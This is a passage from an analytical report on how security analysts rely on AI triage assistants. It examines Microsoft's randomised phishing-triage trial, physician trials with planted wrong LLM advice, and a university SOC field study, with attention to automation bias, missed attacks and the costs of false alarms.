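| Changed their initial decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were most accurate with the hybrid and "what if" styles, with no statistically significant difference between the two. They were fastest with the written rationale. Rajhans reports that participants sometimes accepted it uncritically, and that novices were especially inclined to trust it too much. Language-model assistants typically produce this kind of short written rationale.

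But the results do not show which explanation style helps people catch a wrong verdict. Rajhans did not score the cases with wrong advice separately or include a group without explanations. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but a higher score means only that people reported more trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether people are catching errors, because persuasion can raise it too. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time. People who accept every verdict score 90% but catch no errors, while people who catch half the errors but also reject a fifth of the correct verdicts score only 77%. A more persuasive explanation could therefore improve both accuracy and trust while making wrong verdicts harder to catch. Participants in the study also spent only about 20 seconds on each alert, so they were judging a summary rather than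 investigating the alert.

Analysts seem to give explanations a lot of weight. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts about explanations from AI security tools. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That can be sensible if the explanation makes errors easier to find, but it is dangerous if the explanation only sounds well supported. The survey measured what people said they would accept and did not test whether they could tell these two kinds of explanation apart. Some of the 25 practitioners wanted models to supply reasoning and sources so that they could check the output for errors. One engineer among them warned that a model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect".

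### Assertive wording

A recommendation's wording can change how likely an analyst thinks an error is without adding any evidence. Malamas and Koutras report that participants accepted definite recommendations more often than hedged ones, and that some mentioned the tool's tone when they explained their choice. Definite wording sometimes swayed even participants who had become sceptical. Participants also seemed to slip into automatic acceptance sooner when recommendations were consistently confident than when their confidence varied. As with the study's other findings, the paper gives no numbers for these.

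A language model's confidence may not track its accuracy, as with the attack alerts that Flash-Lite closed with high confidence, so analysts may not have good reason to take it into account. If an assistant hedges every verdict, the hedging doesn't help the analyst decide which ones to check.

Rajhans recommends showing uncertainty on a scale and avoiding simple labels such as "high risk" and "low risk", which Rajhans says cause premature decisions. The recommendation may be sound, but it is not based on the experiment, whose interface deliberately left out such labels.

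### Shared responsibility

When an assistant proposes a verdict and an analyst approves it, the analyst may assume that the assistant has investigated, while the organisation counts the approval as human review. A recorded approval therefore does not show that anyone examined the evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully.

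Some of the 25 practitioners thought that analysts feel less personally accountable for a decision they share with an AI system. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. If this is unclear, analysts may expect to bear less of the loss from a missed attack and so have less reason to check the verdict. The interviews do not show how large this effect is or whether naming one responsible person would reduce it.

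Analysts may not want to share decisions with an assistant. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred work to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little desire for anything in between. Reviewing an assistant's draft is a mix of the two, so some analysts may treat it as fully automated and approve the draft without checking it. But the survey asked only about preferences, and analysts who dislike sharing a decision could just as well redo the whole investigation themselves.

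## Attacks the assistant calls benign: what a randomised trial found

Accepted errors usually stay hidden in a working SOC, so measuring how often analysts accept them requires an experiment in which the researchers already know the right answers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports such an experiment, run for Microsoft with 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict on a malicious email missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who judged such emails without the agent.

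Microsoft's publicity features a different result from the trial, that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Both numbers depend heavily on how Bono designed the experiment.

### Three groups and two planted errors

Bono chose 93 emails at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders and security researchers found that 82 were harmless and 11 malicious. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, the product being tested, classified all 93 correctly.

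That left no errors for analysts to catch, so Bono added some. Bono created ten wrong benign verdicts by taking malicious emails, changing the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and swapping in explanations from similar harmless emails. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. The reverse swap produced five wrong malicious verdicts. Bono made sure that no detail in a borrowed explanation obviously contradicted the email.

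Each analyst judged 25 emails, of which five were attacks and 20 were harmless. One attack had a planted benign verdict and one harmless email had a planted malicious verdict, so the agent's precision and recall in the experiment were both 80%. Bono describes this as close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

Bono assigned the analysts to groups at random. The control group (52 analysts) worked through the emails in random order and saw nothing from the agent. The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on every email, starting with the five it called malicious, then the 20 it called benign. The "Blind" group (59) worked through the emails in the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts and no mention of AI.

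For each email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the message text, a list of links, pictures of what the links led to and cleaned copies of attachments. The Aware group saw the verdict on the main screen, but the agent's explanation was in a text file in the folder, so an analyst could accept a verdict without reading the explanation. Analysts could answer only "malicious" or "not malicious", and could not escalate an email or change an earlier answer.

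Before starting, the Aware group read that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct. Both figures were exact for the group's 25 emails.

### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

The Aware group judged all 25 emails, but Bono calculated the headline results as if the SOC automatically closed those with a benign verdict, as the product does. The calculation therefore counts only that group's work on emails with a malicious verdict, while the control group's results are not filtered this way. It also assumes that the agent makes no errors, just as it made none on the original 93 emails.

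Attacks made up 11.8% of the original emails, so an analyst working alone opens about 8.5 emails for each attack. With a perfect agent and automatic closing, every email the analyst opens is an attack, so filtering alone multiplies the attacks per email opened by 8.5. The gain per minute is smaller, at 6.5 times, because the Aware group spent longer on each malicious email. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80% and a fifth of the emails are attacks, this gain drops to 3.1 times.

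Bono used the Blind group to work out how much of the gain came from the filter. In the headline scenario, automatic closing accounts for 83% of the gain, and seeing the verdicts and explanations accounts for the other 17%.

The second headline result is a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, mostly because precision went from 42% to 100%. Bono acknowledges that the 100% follows from the set-up, in which the agent makes no errors and harmless emails are closed automatically, so analysts have none left to misclassify. Someone who marked every remaining email malicious without reading it would have a perfect F1 score. With the agent at 80% precision and recall, F1 rose to 0.77, an improvement of 48%.

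Microsoft's publicity has presented the rate as a total. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, announced the agent's general release and listed "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results, without "per minute". At the RSA security conference in 2026, Microsoft repeated the figure for malicious emails, again without "per minute", and attributed it to "independent" randomised studies, although Bono works for Microsoft. The control group already caught 79% of attacks, so even a perfect system could have caught only about 1.3 times as many.

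The speed gain could still matter a great deal to a SOC that never finishes its queue. If analysts have two hours a day for reported emails and would leave most of them unread, finding attacks faster lets them find more attacks in that time.

### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

For the behaviour results, Bono no longer assumed automatic closing and looked at all 25 emails. The control group saw no verdicts, so its column shows how analysts judged the same kinds of email unaided.

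| Email and the agent's verdict | What the analyst did | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, called malicious | Caught it | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Attack, called benign (planted) | Missed it | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |
| Harmless, called benign | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, called malicious (planted) | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |

Each analyst had one planted error of each kind, so 46% is about 26 of 56 people and 17% is about 9 of 52. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points. Wrong benign verdicts very probably made analysts miss more attacks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

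About 83% of analysts caught such an attack unaided, and 54% caught it when the agent called it benign. If the wrong verdict didn't help anyone catch an attack they would otherwise have missed, it misled about 35% of the analysts who would have caught the attack unaided.

Bono writes in the abstract that analysts with the agent "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts", but does not mention benign verdicts there. Even for malicious verdicts, the evidence is weak. About 30 of 56 analysts in the Aware group accepted the wrong verdict, and about 25 of 52 in the control group made the same mistake unaided. The data are compatible with anything from a 13-point decrease to a 24-point increase in the error rate, so the trial can't rule out substantial deference to malicious verdicts.

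Deference to benign verdicts also reduced false alarms. The control group wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in the Aware group. Each queue had 19 such emails, so the control group raised about seven false alarms per queue and the Aware group about three.

Analysts could have missed more attacks because they looked less carefully, or because they looked just as carefully but wanted stronger evidence before contradicting the agent. Signal detection theory measures people's ability to distinguish attacks from harmless emails separately from their readiness to call an email malicious. For emails the agent called benign, the ability score (d′) was about 1.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the Aware group. With so few planted errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The groups differed more in readiness, as the Aware group called fewer emails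 malicious, whether they were attacks or not.

About a third of the Aware group may instead have accepted every benign verdict without reading the email, while the rest worked like the control group. That would explain the missed attacks, but the group would then have wrongly flagged about 23% of harmless emails, and it flagged only 14%. The averages fit better if analysts in the Aware group needed stronger evidence before flagging an email, though that may not describe every analyst.

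### How many attacks each arrangement catches

The agent helps with the attacks it recognises and does harm with those it misses, so a SOC needs to add the two together. With an agent that catches 80% of attacks, the trial's figures give:

- Analysts alone: 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 82%
- Analysts who review every email with the agent's verdict: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 81%
- Automatic closing of benign verdicts: 0.8 × 0.88 = 70%

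With full review, the agent barely changed the share of attacks that analysts caught. Its correct verdicts raised the share by about five percentage points, which could be due to chance, and its wrong benign verdicts lowered it by about six. If analysts had caught the planted attacks as often as the control group did, the share caught with full review would have been 87%.

Automatic closing catches 11 fewer attacks in every 100 than full review. With this agent, it can catch at most 80% of attacks, however good the analysts are, because they never see the other 20%.

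Bono nevertheless concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. In the paper's summary, recall is 70% with automatic closing and 79% for the control group. (The behaviour results imply 82% for the control group, and Bono does not explain the discrepancy.) Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduces the difference between the groups to 4 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497).

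But a non-significant difference is weak evidence of no difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better. One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow margin of recall in manual work, for example 3 points either way. The estimate falls outside that margin, but the interval is too wide to show whether the true difference does.

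The adjustment is hard to follow. Bono reports that analysts with less than a year's experience had 8 to 9 points higher recall, and they made up 20% of the Aware group and 31% of the control group. That imbalance would explain a difference of about one point between the groups, but the adjustment removed about five.

A better agent would change the comparison. If analysts behaved as they did in the trial, recall would be:

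| Agent's recall | Automatic closing | Full review with verdicts | Analysts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 81% | 82% |
| 90% | 79% | 85% | 82% |
| 95% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| 100% | 88% | 88% | 82% |

Closing alerts automatically outperforms analysts working alone once the agent catches about 93% of attacks. Amazon's agent and Tsegai and colleagues' redesigned system both exceeded that rate in tests on other kinds of alert, but many of the assistants tested so far fell well short. The figures for full review are probably optimistic when the agent's recall is high, because analysts who rarely see an error may become less likely to notice one.

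### What it costs to review benign verdicts

Analysts agreed with most of the correct benign verdicts but overrode 54% of the wrong ones, so review caught more than half of the attacks that automatic closing would have missed. Bono argues that reviewing benign verdicts brings minimal protection because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway, but that doesn't follow from these results.

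The argument from time is stronger, although the paper's table of times contains an error. It lists all times in seconds per email, but the Aware group's figures are 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the "full corpus", which cannot be an average of the other two. The numbers fit if they are minutes and the last is the total for 25 emails (5 × 2.8 + 20 × 1.8 = 50). The control group's figures fit the same way.

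On that reading, reviewing the 20 benign verdicts took about 36 minutes and caught 0.54 attacks on average, or one every 67 minutes. Reviewing the five malicious verdicts took about 14 minutes, assuming each took as long as a malicious email, and caught 3.5 attacks, or one every four minutes. An analyst with limited time should start with the malicious verdicts.

When analysts reviewed the benign verdicts, they also mistook about 2.7 harmless emails per queue for attacks, or five for each attack they caught.

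As attacks become rarer, each extra attack caught takes more review time and brings more false alarms. If 11.8% of emails are attacks, as in Bono's original sample, and the agent's precision and recall are still 80%, each extra attack caught takes about two hours of review and brings about nine false alarms. Under the checking rule, review is worthwhile if missing an attack is worse than spending that time and handling those false alarms. Two hours seems worth spending to catch a phishing email that would have given an attacker a working password, but may be wasted on one that the recipient recognised and would never have clicked.

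Bono's case for automatic closing is therefore reasonable for a SOC whose analysts have more valuable work to do, but it depends on a judgement about costs.

### Acceptance was partly rational

The trial paid analysts for points and speed. A correctly identified attack earned four points and a correctly identified harmless email earned one, since missing an attack is much more costly than raising a false alarm. Suppose an analyst thinks an email has a probability q of being an attack. Calling it malicious earns 4q points on average, and calling it benign earns 1 − q. Calling it malicious is better when

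4q > 1 − q, or q > 0.2

So an analyst trying to earn points should call an email malicious only if the chance of an attack is above 20%.

The Aware group had read that 95% of the assistant's benign verdicts were correct, so an email it called benign had a 5% chance of being an attack. Accepting such a verdict earns 0.95 points on average, and overriding it earns 0.2. Overriding scores better only if the analyst's own evidence raises the chance of an attack above 20%. That evidence must be nearly five times as likely to appear in an attack as in a harmless email.

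Control analysts had no such starting point, because Bono didn't tell them that a fifth of their emails were attacks. Anyone who guessed that share correctly would have started exactly at the 20% threshold, where the slightest suspicious sign justifies calling an email malicious. This may be partly why the control group raised so many false alarms. The difference in starting points also means that some of the extra attacks the Aware group missed were a sensible response to accurate information and the scoring.

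The scoring rewarded analysts for accepting every verdict. Someone who agreed with all 25 would have earned 35 of the 40 possible points. Judging by the behaviour results, the Aware group averaged about 33 points and the control group about 29. Accepting every verdict would also have been much faster, and payment depended on an analyst's rank in speed and accuracy combined. The top tenth received $85 and everyone below the top 30% received $35. Bono paid only $15 for work that was not in good faith, which may have discouraged analysts from rushing.

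Incentives do not explain the whole pattern. They should have made analysts defer even more to malicious verdicts. A malicious verdict puts the chance of an attack at 80%, and overriding it is worthwhile only if the analyst's own evidence lowers that chance below 20%. To do that, the evidence must be more than 16 times as likely to come from a harmless email as from an attack. Yet 46% of the Aware group overrode the wrong malicious verdict. Perhaps analysts examined flagged emails more closely because they expected to find something, or did not take the stated accuracy literally.

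The case for automatic closing also depends on the scoring, which counts a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm. In an average queue, reviewing the benign verdicts gained 2.2 points from attacks caught and lost 2.7 from false alarms, a net loss of 0.5 points even before counting the time spent. On accuracy alone, review would break even if a missed attack were about five times as bad as a false alarm, and would be clearly better at ten times.

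### What the trial leaves uncertain

The planted errors differ from real ones because the agent had actually recognised these attacks, and analysts working alone caught most of them. Emails that fool the agent may be harder for people too, in which case review would catch fewer than 54%. Review could also catch more, because a real wrong explanation might contain a claim that the email plainly contradicts, and Bono had removed obvious conflicts of that kind. All the wrong benign verdicts came from ten emails, so a few unusually convincing ones could have affected the result.

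The order of the emails could also account for some of the difference in missed attacks, through practice, tiredness or changed expectations. The Aware group saw the attack with the planted benign verdict somewhere between the sixth and the last email, after a run of mostly malicious ones, but the control group could see that attack at any point. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of the verdicts. However, the paper's behaviour results leave out the Blind group.

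The order of the emails also weakens Bono's conclusion that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails because it used the agent to direct its attention. Four of the group's five malicious emails were among the first five it saw, when people were still learning the task and would probably have been slower anyway. If so, the headline gain in attacks found per minute is more likely to be too low than too high.

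Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, including three from the Aware group and four from the control group, and describes such scores as significantly below guessing. But someone who flipped a coin for each of the 25 emails would score below 40% about one time in nine. If the score is the share of correct answers, the cut-off would also remove very suspicious analysts, who flag almost everything and so catch most attacks. It would keep anyone who accepted every verdict, since they would be 92% correct. The exclusions probably had little effect because there were so few, and Bono reports that they did not change the qualitative results.

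The trial also differed from a normal shift. The analysts came from outside Microsoft, so they would not have recognised its usual newsletters and suppliers, which may have led the control group to raise more false alarms. They used the agent for a single session, too short for habits of reliance to develop. Bono tested the product before its general release and expected its accuracy to improve. Bono's employer sells the agent, although the paper publishes the least flattering result in full.

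In its documentation for the version that also handles identity and cloud alerts, Microsoft mentions the phishing agent's improvements in "controlled evaluations". But Bono's trial included only emails, so it gives no direct evidence of how analysts would treat other wrong benign verdicts, for example on a compromised account.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Medicine is a useful comparison because physicians also judge cases with a language model's advice and can miss serious problems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the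 physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians offered advice without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so.

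If all of the loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it would be about 28 points on each of them. That is close to the 29 points in Bono's trial, but Bono's control group had no advice, while the physicians in the comparison group had advice without planted errors. The physician trial therefore shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, and some of those who went wrong might have done so without any advice. Still, it suggests that a model's errors can mislead people even after 20 hours of training.

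Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem and used a language model's own errors, whereas Bono relied on artificial ones. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the model's answer with its cited sources and let them revise. The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

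Physicians abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 decisions (35%) in which they were right at first and the model was wrong. This matches the estimate from Bono's trial of the share of analysts the wrong verdict misled, though the samples are small and the agreement is partly luck. The physicians' rate is notable because they had already worked out and recorded their own answers, which analysts who see the verdict first have not done.

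The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. When physicians thought that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they thought none did, they abandoned it in only 2 of 25. Chanda and colleagues had asked them to judge the sources separately from the answer, but physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The result therefore doesn't prove that the citations changed their minds, though it does show that people can look at the evidence behind a wrong answer and become more convinced that the answer is right.

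*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of whether warnings help. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI use judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Bono's Aware group had only a general cue, an overall accuracy rate, which did not help them find the one benign verdict in 20 that was wrong.

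## Benign activity the assistant calls malicious: wasted investigation and lost trust

When the assistant calls benign activity malicious and an analyst accepts the verdict, the SOC investigates an attack that never happened. Until someone discovers the mistake, the investigation takes up analysts' time and may disrupt the work of people who did nothing wrong. If this happens often, analysts may stop acting on the assistant's correct warnings too.

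### One false alarm, from draft to closure

The Companion that Banstola and colleagues tested in a university SOC gave a verdict of this kind. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own internet address. A detection rule fired because some data-stealing malware uses such sites to report where its victim is. The alert linked to a page about one sample of that malware, only as background, but the Companion treated the link as a finding. Its draft named the malware as though it were on the machine, but also included the result of a search that had found no matching activity there.

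The analyst closed the ticket as benign, so the error did little harm. If the analyst had accepted the draft, the ticket would probably have gone to a second-tier analyst, who would have searched the machine for malware that wasn't there. Such a search can take a long time because no single log is enough to confirm that a machine is clean. The SOC might also have cut the machine off from the network until the search ended. This stops the work of everyone who depends on the machine, which is one person for a laptop but can be many for a server. Blocking a suspicious address that belongs to a business partner can also delay orders or payments until someone lifts the block.

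Some SOCs let software take these steps by itself. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners. In one, a security chief described a language-model system that judges an incident's severity, then isolates machines or disables accounts. A wrong malicious verdict from such a system can lock someone out before an analyst sees it. Only five posts described handing whole classes of task to a model in this way.

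### Hours lost

The analysts' time that goes into false alarms is

hours lost = N × (1 − b) × f × m / 60

Here N is the number of alerts and m is the minutes an investigation takes. As before, b is the base rate and f is the share of harmless alerts wrongly called malicious.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, provide a rough value for m. Two researchers worked through eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with an early version of the Companion. The four tickets they first did by hand took an average of 16 minutes. With that figure and the invented assistant from earlier (recall of 90%, f of 5%), the loss is:

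| Base rate | Hours lost per 1,000 alerts | Time lost per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 8 minutes |
| 2% | 13 | 44 minutes |
| 0.01% | 13 | 148 hours |

Most alerts are harmless at every base rate in the table, so f applies to nearly the whole queue and the total is large. A lower base rate barely raises that total, but the SOC catches far fewer attacks for about the same lost time.

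Real queues can be much longer. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied four years of network alerts at an American supercomputing centre. Its SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were linked to successful attacks. If an assistant called just 1% of the harmless alerts malicious, investigating each for 16 minutes would take between 64 and 357 hours a day. The SOC's nine members together work about 72 hours in a normal day.

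This overstates the cost, because one event can set off many alerts. After a break-in at the centre in 2021, the attacker tried to log in to other machines from the compromised server, setting off 1,069 alerts of a single type. One investigation could cover all of them, so N should count separate investigations where possible.

The hours spent investigating these false alarms are extra work only if the SOC would otherwise have closed the alerts without investigating. In a SOC that used to investigate every alert by hand, a false alarm from the assistant just means the analyst saves no time on that alert. Analysts also raise false alarms of their own. In Microsoft's trial, a wrong malicious verdict made them only slightly more likely to flag a harmless email, and the difference could be chance.

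The value of f depends on what counts as harmless. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts as "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched something the organisation had a legitimate reason for, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system needs. An assistant that doesn't know the reason may well call the activity malicious. At least another 27% came from attacks that failed. Calling these malicious is correct about the attacker's intent, but a SOC that has no time to deal with failed attacks may regard the alerts as false alarms.

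### The Companion in daily use

Banstola and colleagues' fourteen-month study in a security operations centre (SOC), published in September 2026, shows how analysts responded when an assistant called the Companion labelled benign activity malicious in real alerts. Two researchers worked shifts in the SOC and used the Companion themselves before offering it to other analysts. It mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model small enough for a single machine inside the SOC, so sensitive data stayed on the organisation's network. Analysts could inspect every query, ask follow-up questions and rewrite the Companion's standing instructions.

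Six experienced analysts voluntarily used the assistant on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused all or part of the draft's text in 98 closing reports (91%), and copied it almost word for word in 35.

Analysts accepted the Companion's judgement less often. Their verdict matched the Companion's on 72 tickets (67%). On 29, one verdict was uncertain and the other was not, and on 7 the verdicts contradicted each other. In 34 reports, analysts also replaced the recommended action, such as isolating a machine or blocking an address, with a recommendation to do nothing. A high rate of reuse therefore doesn't mean that analysts agreed with the conclusions.

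The counts in the paper are detailed enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts contradicted seven of the 30 malicious verdicts and none of the 38 benign ones.

Analysts closed 26 tickets as benign after the Companion gave an uncertain verdict, and local knowledge explains many of these decisions. Fifteen of the tickets concerned a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a computer reachable from outside its network. Both attackers and students running their own devices use these tunnels. The analysts knew how common the student use was on their campus, but the Companion had no tool for finding out. In all 26 cases the analyst also removed the stated uncertainty from the report,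 so later readers see only a benign verdict.

### The seven contradicted verdicts

Banstola and colleagues found only one clear error by the Companion among the seven, the case of the malware link. They regard the other six as judgement calls. Five of these depended on how much an address's clean reputation should count against traffic that matched a known attack pattern. In four of the five, the traffic came from large cloud providers' address ranges, and the firewall had already blocked it. The Companion called it malicious, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign because nothing had got through.

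Perhaps the Companion was judging whether someone had attempted an attack, while the analyst was judging whether there was anything left to do. Quickly closing a ticket that seems to need no further action is often sensible, but it can be a mistake, because a failed attack may precede a successful one. The day before the 2021 break-in that Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker tried several other machines at the centre without success.

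f depends heavily on how one counts these cases. If the analysts were right all seven times, the Companion called 7 of 71 harmless alerts malicious, or about 10%. If its only error was the malware case, the figure is 1 in 65, or about 1.5%. The formula would give more than six times as many lost hours with the first figure as with the second. Neither figure describes the whole queue, because analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion.

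Agreement is even harder to interpret, because the analysts had read the Companion's draft before they decided, and nobody independently established whether each alert was malicious. The 72 matching verdicts could include attacks that both the analysts and the Companion called benign, and harmless events that both called malicious. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts "were not independent evaluators" and suggest hiring others to redo some of the tickets.

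They nonetheless write that their observations seem to ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much, since the analysts changed verdicts, struck out recommendations and caught an invented web domain. This is good evidence that the analysts took care with malicious and uncertain verdicts, but it provides little evidence about how they handled the 38 benign verdicts, all of which they accepted. Those verdicts may all have been correct, but the records would look the same if one of them had been an attack that nobody noticed. The conditions also favoured caution, because SOC managers had picked the more experienced analysts, who used the Companion unofficially and at their own risk.

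### How much time it saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of the time per ticket. Of the top two, one closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes and had estimated before the trial that the work took 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The other took 7.6 minutes and had estimated about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, which is longer than this analyst's estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and near the bottom of the 20 to 30 minutes estimated for a complex one.

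The measured times include interruptions, so the true saving could be larger. It could also be smaller, because the analysts guessed the manual times and may have given the Companion easier tickets.

The eight timed tickets from the earlier paper avoid the guesswork, but whichever method came second benefited from what the researchers had already learned about the ticket. When they worked by hand first, the second pass with the assistant was 56% faster. When they used the assistant first, the assistant pass was only 4% faster than the manual pass that followed. Comparing first passes only, the average was 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, a saving of 37%. This falls within the 30–50% range, but it rests on four tickets for each method, and the researchers were timing their own tool.

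### Checking a correct verdict also takes time

A draft that saves an analyst six minutes saves no time overall if the analyst spends six minutes checking it, even if the draft is right. Checking correct verdicts can take longer than investigating false alarms. In the example with 1,000 alerts and a 2% base rate, the assistant gives 949 correct verdicts. Spending two minutes checking each would take 32 hours, compared with 13 hours for investigating all 49 false alarms.

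In the university SOC, the effort of checking the Companion's results seems to have discouraged analysts from using it. Its first version reported the results of its lookups as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand. Analysts used it for only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts used it on 48% of tickets in the last four weeks of the recorded period. Growing familiarity and a new report layout may also have contributed to the rise.

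An analyst can use a screenshot to confirm quickly that a lookup happened, but still has to judge whether the result matters. In the malware case, the page about the malware was genuine but had nothing to do with the machine.

Practitioners on Reddit praise the efficiency of language-model tools more often than they complain about checking and correcting the output. Nath and colleagues counted 54 posts with a positive view of the tools' efficiency and 10 with a negative one. One practitioner, whose SOC had replaced its scripted automation with a language-model tool, reported spending nearly four times as much effort on correcting the tool as on incidents. Another had to check and fix a pattern for firewall rules and was unsure whether the model had saved any time. By contrast, one analyst reported that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two.

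In their April 2026 preprint, Nath and colleagues wrote that checking offsets the reported gains in efficiency. The published version omits that sentence, and the post counts don't establish whether it is true. People chose what to post about, and the researchers could not verify anyone's job. Of the posts about tasks for which people had adopted the tools, only 18% were about triage or incident response.

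### From false alarms to ignored warnings

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, practitioners described their worries shifting from false positives to attacks missed through overreliance. False alarms can also cause missed attacks through the opposite problem, which researchers call disuse, where people stop responding to an aid that is often wrong.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises earlier experiments on how people respond to unreliable alarms. People who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time tended to respond to about that percentage of alarms. When they had no good way to check an alarm, they drifted towards responding to all of them or none.

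Analysts who match their responses to the assistant's reliability in this way can miss attacks. In the example with 1,000 alerts, 27% of the assistant's malicious verdicts are correct. An analyst who investigated every alert flagged as malicious would find 18 of the 20 attacks, but one who investigated a random 27% of those alerts would find about 5. Real analysts would choose better than at random, but they would still miss some of the attacks that the assistant had correctly flagged.

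Layman and Roden tested a milder version of the problem by asking 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, to judge simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and its median precision was 33%, compared with 80% for the other group.

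The base rate alone could explain the lower precision, though Layman and Roden see it as a sign that false alarms harm analysts' judgement. People who performed like the first group would have had a precision of roughly 30–40% on the second group's alarms, because there were fewer real attacks to find. The two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 75% and 76%.

The group with more false alarms caught fewer attacks on average (69% versus 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Sessions lasted under an hour and participants got no feedback during the main task, so they had little chance to lose trust in the alarms. Analysts may stop relying on alarms only after weeks of false ones, or after a few bad early experiences like those that seem to have made some participants in Malamas and Koutras's study distrustful.

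Evidence from working SOCs is mostly anecdotal. Yang and colleagues cite the breach of the retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts in time but the SOC did not act on them. The example does not show that earlier false alarms were the reason. They also cite interviews in which SOC staff were surprisingly unconcerned about false positives, and later research that suggests this was because most of these alerts were benign triggers. Analysts may tolerate alerts they can easily explain but lose trust in a tool that reports malware that does not exist.

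A SOC can also respond to false alarms by silencing them, which may create a lasting blind spot. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers had added exceptions to rules 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years, and those on the only rule covering an attack technique lasted about as long as the rest. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exceptions based on a file's name or location just by choosing a suitable file name.

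Each exception may have been sensible, and the study did not measure how many attacks the exceptions hid. But analysts can suppress an assistant's warnings just as easily by telling it what to treat as harmless. One analyst in the university SOC told the Companion that everything ending in the university's own domain was "not malicious", which would include a university machine under an attacker's control.

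## What a missed attack costs compared with a wasted investigation

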